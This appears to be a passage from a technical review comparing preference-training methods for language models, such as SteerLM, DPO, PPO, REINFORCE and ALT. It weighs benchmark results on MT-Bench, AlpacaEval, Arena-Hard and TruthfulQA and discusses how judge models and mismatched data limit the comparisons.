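The best method depends on the benchmark. SteerLM 2.0 leads on MT-Bench, DPO on TruthfulQA and Arena-Hard, and PPO on AlpacaEval. Response length explains little of this variation, because all six models' responses averaged between 1,444 and 1,532 characters.

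Most of the leads are small. Each Arena-Hard score has a 95% confidence interval of more than two points either way, so DPO's interval overlaps with those of SteerLM 2.0 and the SFT model. On AlpacaEval, where each figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points, PPO beat plain SFT by only 0.3 points, and DPO and SteerLM 2.0 scored below it. The MT-Bench scores need extra caution because the team also used MT-Bench to choose which saved version of a model to report.

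*HelpSteer2* suggests that SteerLM 2.0 does well on MT-Bench because it compares ten similar responses to each prompt. Comparing them can teach it to avoid small mistakes, which matters on prompts with several requirements. But plain SteerLM doesn't compare responses and still scored 8.17, more than either DPO model, so the comparisons can explain at most 0.11 points of SteerLM 2.0's lead.

TruthfulQA is scored without a model judge, so DPO's gain there cannot reflect a judge's bias. The paper attributes the gain to the helpfulness ratings, which track correctness so closely that DPO learned to tell right answers from wrong ones. It attributes PPO's decline to the small number of multiple-choice questions among the HelpSteer2 prompts. Neither explanation is fully convincing, because PPO's reward weighted correctness above every other attribute, and DPO's first round improved the TruthfulQA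 score using the same prompts. A simpler explanation may be that DPO and TruthfulQA both compare given texts, whereas PPO trains only on the model's own outputs.

The closest comparison in the experiment is between SteerLM 2.0 and the second round of DPO. Both sampled ten responses to each of 20,000 Daring Anteater prompts and used the same reward model, but DPO kept only the best and worst response to each prompt. After one round, SteerLM 2.0 scored higher than DPO on MT-Bench (8.24 to 8.09) but lower on Arena-Hard (38.8 to 42.5), so neither method has a clear overall advantage.

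PPO trained on about 8,000 responses (64 updates of 128 each), while the second round of DPO and each round of SteerLM 2.0 drew on 200,000. The team tried five learning rates and five KL penalties for PPO, and four learning rates and two KL penalties for DPO, but reports only one setting for SteerLM 2.0. Longer training might have improved PPO's results, and more tuning might have improved SteerLM 2.0's.

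The experiment is a cleaner test of a narrower question, whether tags improve on plain SFT when the conversations are the same. On OpenAssistant, whose volunteers wrote responses of very uneven quality, adding tags raised MT-Bench from 6.75 to 7.44, length-controlled AlpacaEval from 13.9% to 20.9% and Arena-Hard from 9.8 to 19.2. Responses also became about 50% longer, which may have helped on Arena-Hard, but TruthfulQA rose too, from 0.514 to 0.571. On Daring Anteater, where most responses were already good, tags helped only on MT-Bench.

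This fits the Bayes argument for conditioning. But the team did not train a model only on the OpenAssistant responses that its reward model rated highest, so filtering alone might have achieved the same gain.

The choice of training conversations mattered far more than the method. Replacing OpenAssistant with Daring Anteater, without tags or preference training, raised the Arena-Hard score from 9.8 to 39.6, while all the models in the table score within 3.4 points of each other.

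### Conditioned and contrastive methods on Zephyr's SFT model

Zhang and colleagues used reward-augmented DPO to train Zephyr's SFT model on UltraFeedback and compared the method with others that use scores. NCA and InfoNCA each appear twice, apparently once trained on pairs and once on full sets of scored responses. The win rates are from AlpacaEval 2.0, and the lengths are in characters.

| Method | Length-controlled (%) | Raw (%) | Average length |
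|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.21 | 3.94 | 893 |
| SteerLM | – | 8.21 | 1,585 |
| Directional Preference Alignment | 11.13 | 10.58 | 1,671 |
| DPO | 11.60 | 8.58 | 1,240 |
| NCA, pairs | 11.50 | 8.43 | 1,287 |
| NCA, scored responses | 12.87 | 9.56 | 1,364 |
| InfoNCA, pairs | 13.68 | 11.00 | 1,449 |
| InfoNCA, scored responses | 14.83 | 11.34 | 1,338 |
| Reward-augmented DPO | 16.66 | 13.37 | 1,812 |

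SteerLM has the lowest raw win rate of the trained models, slightly below DPO's, although its answers are 28% longer. Controlling for length would probably put it further behind. That correction reverses the result for Directional Preference Alignment, which beats DPO by two points on raw win rate but loses by half a point after controlling for length.

On pairs, InfoNCA has the same loss as DPO, yet the two models in the table differ by 2.1 points on the length-controlled measure. The difference must come from something else, such as the choice of pairs, the training settings or chance. Reward-augmented DPO leads InfoNCA with scored responses by 1.8 points, a smaller gap, so that lead is weak evidence for a better method.

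Comparing the two versions of each contrastive method is safer, since the same people probably trained both. NCA scored 1.4 points higher when trained on scored responses than on pairs, and InfoNCA scored 1.2 points higher. Each gain is close to the sampling error, but both are consistent with the small benefit Chen and colleagues found from adding more responses per prompt.

Zhang and colleagues tuned DPO by searching over three values of β and three batch sizes, then reused the chosen settings for their own method, which makes their comparison with plain DPO fair. They do not say who trained the SteerLM, NCA and InfoNCA models or how much those models were tuned.

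A second comparison in the same paper, between models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, looks far more decisive.

| Model | Length-controlled (%) | Raw (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-augmented DPO, five attributes | 56.57 | 52.19 | 1,840 |
| SimPO | 53.70 | 47.50 | 1,777 |
| OpenChat | 17.48 | 11.36 | 1,362 |

However, the training data do not match. Reward-augmented DPO and SimPO both used Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses, ranked by the reward model ArmoRM, though the paper does not say whether the responses were the same. For OpenChat, the paper gives only the starting model and the training method, Conditioned-RLFT. OpenChat's win rate is also lower than the 22.92% that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had before any of this training, so OpenChat's training made the model worse on this benchmark.

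The 39-point gap is therefore almost no evidence of whether conditioning works, because the winning model is also conditioned, on scores for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following, complexity and depth. Its 2.9-point lead over SimPO could be sampling error, and changes to the data can have a larger effect. SimPO scored only 44.7% in Meng and colleagues' experiment, where the smaller PairRM ranked the responses.

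### Words or numbers as labels

ALT, a method from Abadal Lloret and colleagues, labels each response with a phrase such as "nontoxic" instead of a score. It follows the same cycle as Quark, but uses these phrases in place of Quark's special tokens.

In the dialogue experiment, GPT-3.5 chose among four labels: "Harmful", "Harmless and not helpful", "Harmless and helpful", and "Harmless and very helpful". Pythia 2.8B trained for 20 rounds, each with 2,048 prompts from HH-RLHF.

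For the SteerLM baseline, the researchers translated the same four labels into numbers, so that the best one became "harmful:0,helpful:2". Their version differs from the original in several ways:

- GPT-3.5 supplies the ratings, instead of an attribute prediction model.
- It has two attributes with two or three values each, instead of seven with ten.
- It trains for 20 small rounds on the model's own responses, instead of mainly on existing conversations.

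The baseline is closer to Quark with numerical labels than to SteerLM. But the experiment used the same judge, categories and training procedure for both kinds of label, so it is a good test of whether wording matters.

Phrases worked much better than numbers. With phrases, the number of responses that GPT-3.5 rated harmless and very helpful rose by 49%, and the number it rated harmful fell by half. With numbers, neither of the two helpful categories rose above its level in the SFT model, and the model became less harmful by refusing to answer or changing the subject.

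The numerical version also reached a very high perplexity, meaning its text had moved far from what the SFT model would write. ALT's perplexity stayed close to the SFT model's and was similar to DPO's. In one published example, a user asked for a shampoo prank to play on a sister, and the SteerLM version replied three times that the sister was not a person living in the world. But high perplexity alone does not prove that text is bad. The responses people preferred in HH-RLHF had a perplexity of about 190, too high to fit on the researchers' chart.

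The difference probably arises because a pretrained model already associates "very helpful" with a certain kind of text but has to learn what "helpful:2" means from the training data. *Steerable by Design* also found that plain-language instructions worked better than tags on a Pythia model of the same size. Larger models may learn numerical labels more easily, as SteerLM's good results with 43 and 70 billion parameters suggest.

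The comparison with DPO is much weaker evidence. ALT produced fewer harmful responses than the DPO model and was nearly as helpful, but the researchers had downloaded the DPO model instead of training it themselves. The DPO model's responses averaged about 240 tokens, and more than 70% of them reached the 256-token limit, compared with about 10% for ALT, so most of the DPO responses that GPT-3.5 evaluated were unfinished.

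Abadal Lloret and colleagues also tested the open-ended comments that Liu and colleagues had left to later work. GPT-3.5 wrote a short remark on each summary of a Reddit post, such as "Inaccurate details, lacks coverage, somewhat coherent." Training on these remarks did not help. GPT-4 preferred the resulting summaries to the SFT model's 51% of the time and to PPO's 33%. The researchers noticed that GPT-3.5 sometimes made contradictory remarks about the same summary, so a more consistent judge might give a different result.

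### Offline against online training

Wang and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a finished chat model. They trained it with plain, margin and scaled DPO on the HelpSteer2-Preference pairs. They also trained it online with PPO and leave-one-out REINFORCE, using their best reward model for both.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard | Average length (characters) |
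|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 |
| Plain DPO | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 | 1,502 |
| Margin DPO | 8.58 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 1,497 |
| Scaled DPO | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 | 1,515 |
| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |

The three DPO losses differ by 0.3 points on Arena-Hard and 0.7 on AlpacaEval, while REINFORCE beats the best of them by 32.1 and 16.5 points. The choice between offline losses looks minor by comparison. The DPO models scored about three points below the starting model on Arena-Hard, but the confidence intervals overlap. DPO also made answers 13% shorter, which can lower a model's score on a benchmark that does not correct for length.

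Online training does not account for the whole difference. PPO was also online and used the same prompts and reward model as REINFORCE, yet it gained only 2.9 points on Arena-Hard. In the earlier experiment on Llama 3 70B, PPO gained 0.3. Lack of tuning was not the obvious cause this time, since the team searched over 75 combinations of settings for PPO, eight for REINFORCE and six for DPO.

Wang and colleagues think PPO's separate model for estimating future reward introduced bias and instability, which REINFORCE avoids. REINFORCE also sampled four times as many responses per training step, so the two algorithms did not have equal amounts of data.

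DPO had other disadvantages. It learned from fixed responses, about three quarters of which came from models smaller than the one being trained. The online methods trained on the model's own responses. They also benefited indirectly from the helpfulness ratings, because the reward model had learned from both ratings and comparisons. The team did not run DPO on new responses written by the model and ranked by the same reward model, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of online training from the effect of better data.

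Training on new responses can bring large gains, but a single round may add little. When Sun and colleagues had the 70B model write new responses before each round of offline training, three rounds matched online training. In *HelpSteer2*, however, one round of new responses raised DPO's Arena-Hard score only from 41.8 to 42.5.

Conditioned models can also learn from their own responses, as in Quark and ALT. Abadal Lloret and colleagues tested ALT on summarisation with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. GPT-4 preferred ALT's summaries to PPO's exactly half the time, although PPO's were 46% longer. The researchers report that ALT needed about a fifth as much training data as PPO, counted in prompts. For each prompt, though, ALT generated 96 summaries, about two million in total, and trained on ten of the 96. Supervised methods, like reinforcement learning, can therefore benefit from training on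 new responses, but this requires a judge that can rate a very large number of them.

PPO and REINFORCE also need more compute than DPO. Wang and colleagues report 16 node-hours for DPO, 50 for PPO and 64 for REINFORCE, on nodes with eight GPUs each. Training the reward model took roughly another 32 node-hours. A developer with only a fixed set of preference pairs and a small budget still has to choose an offline method. For a developer with a strong reward model, switching to REINFORCE or repeating the sampling is likely to improve results more than switching between offline losses.

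### How far to trust the judges

All four works rely mainly on judge models, which can rate the same outputs differently. In the summarisation test, a reward model gave Quark's summaries an average of 3.52 and PPO's 3.38, but GPT-4 preferred Quark's in only 36% of comparisons. Which method came out ahead therefore depended on the judge.

A scoring service can also change between experiments. Abadal Lloret and colleagues report that ALT reduced toxicity by 62% compared with PPO (0.082 against 0.218), but they took PPO's figure from earlier work that used an older version of Google's Perspective API. When they rescored the original Quark model with the newer version, its toxicity score fell from 0.196 to 0.148. If PPO's score had fallen by the same proportion, ALT's reduction would be about 50%.

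The risk is greatest when one model both labels the training data and judges the results, as GPT-3.5 did in the dialogue test. ALT and its SteerLM baseline were both trained on GPT-3.5's labels, so comparing them is fair in one sense, but it shows only which one GPT-3.5 rated higher. The DPO model was at a disadvantage because it was trained on human choices. The Zephyr comparison and Chen and colleagues' benchmarks carry a similar risk. The two NVIDIA experiments avoid most of this problem because people supplied the original judgements.

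The final judge can still be unreliable when the training data come from humans. The REINFORCE model scored 85.0 on Arena-Hard, ahead of GPT-4o at 79.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 79.2. Wang and colleagues warn that the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, is generally considered weaker than those two models and may not be able to assess such answers properly. The REINFORCE model's answers were also 27% longer than the starting model's. Its 19.5-point gain on length-controlled AlpacaEval suggests that much of the improvement was real, but the Arena-Hard score probably exaggerates it.

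The comparisons are also limited by the age of their models. The newest starting model is Llama 3.1, from 2024, and the Zephyr and Pythia models are older and much smaller. None of the four works compares SteerLM, DPO and noise-contrastive training in a matched test on a model from 2025 or 2026. The scores for Olmo 3 after each stage of training show what DPO added to a newer model, but there are no scores for a conditioned or noise-contrastive model to compare them with.

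### The evidence by family

The table includes two results from earlier comparisons, one by Chen and colleagues for NCA and one by Zhang and colleagues for reward-augmented DPO, because those comparisons are better matched than the Zephyr one.

| Family | Best evidence for it | Best evidence against it | What was held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-conditioned SFT, including SteerLM | Tags raised all four benchmark scores on OpenAssistant in *HelpSteer2* | On Daring Anteater, tags helped only on MT-Bench | Base model and conversations, in both cases |
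| DPO | Highest TruthfulQA score in *HelpSteer2*, a test with no judge model | No gain on Arena-Hard for Wang and colleagues, and far behind REINFORCE | For: base model and SFT data. Against: starting model and prompts, but not responses |
| InfoNCA and NCA | NCA avoided the damage that DPO did to Mixtral's reasoning in Chen and colleagues' tests | On Zephyr's SFT model, InfoNCA and DPO differed by 2.1 points on pairs, where their losses are identical | For: starting model and pairs. Against: starting model and source dataset; tuning unknown |
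| DPO with scores in the prompt | Beat plain DPO on AlpacaEval from all five starting models that Zhang and colleagues tried | Its lead over InfoNCA was only 1.8 points | For: starting models, original pairs and settings. Against: starting model and source dataset; tuning unknown |
| Online reinforcement learning | REINFORCE gained 19.5 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval | PPO gained almost nothing on AlpacaEval in *HelpSteer2* and lowered TruthfulQA | For: same model before and after training. Against: SFT model; PPO saw far fewer responses than the other methods |
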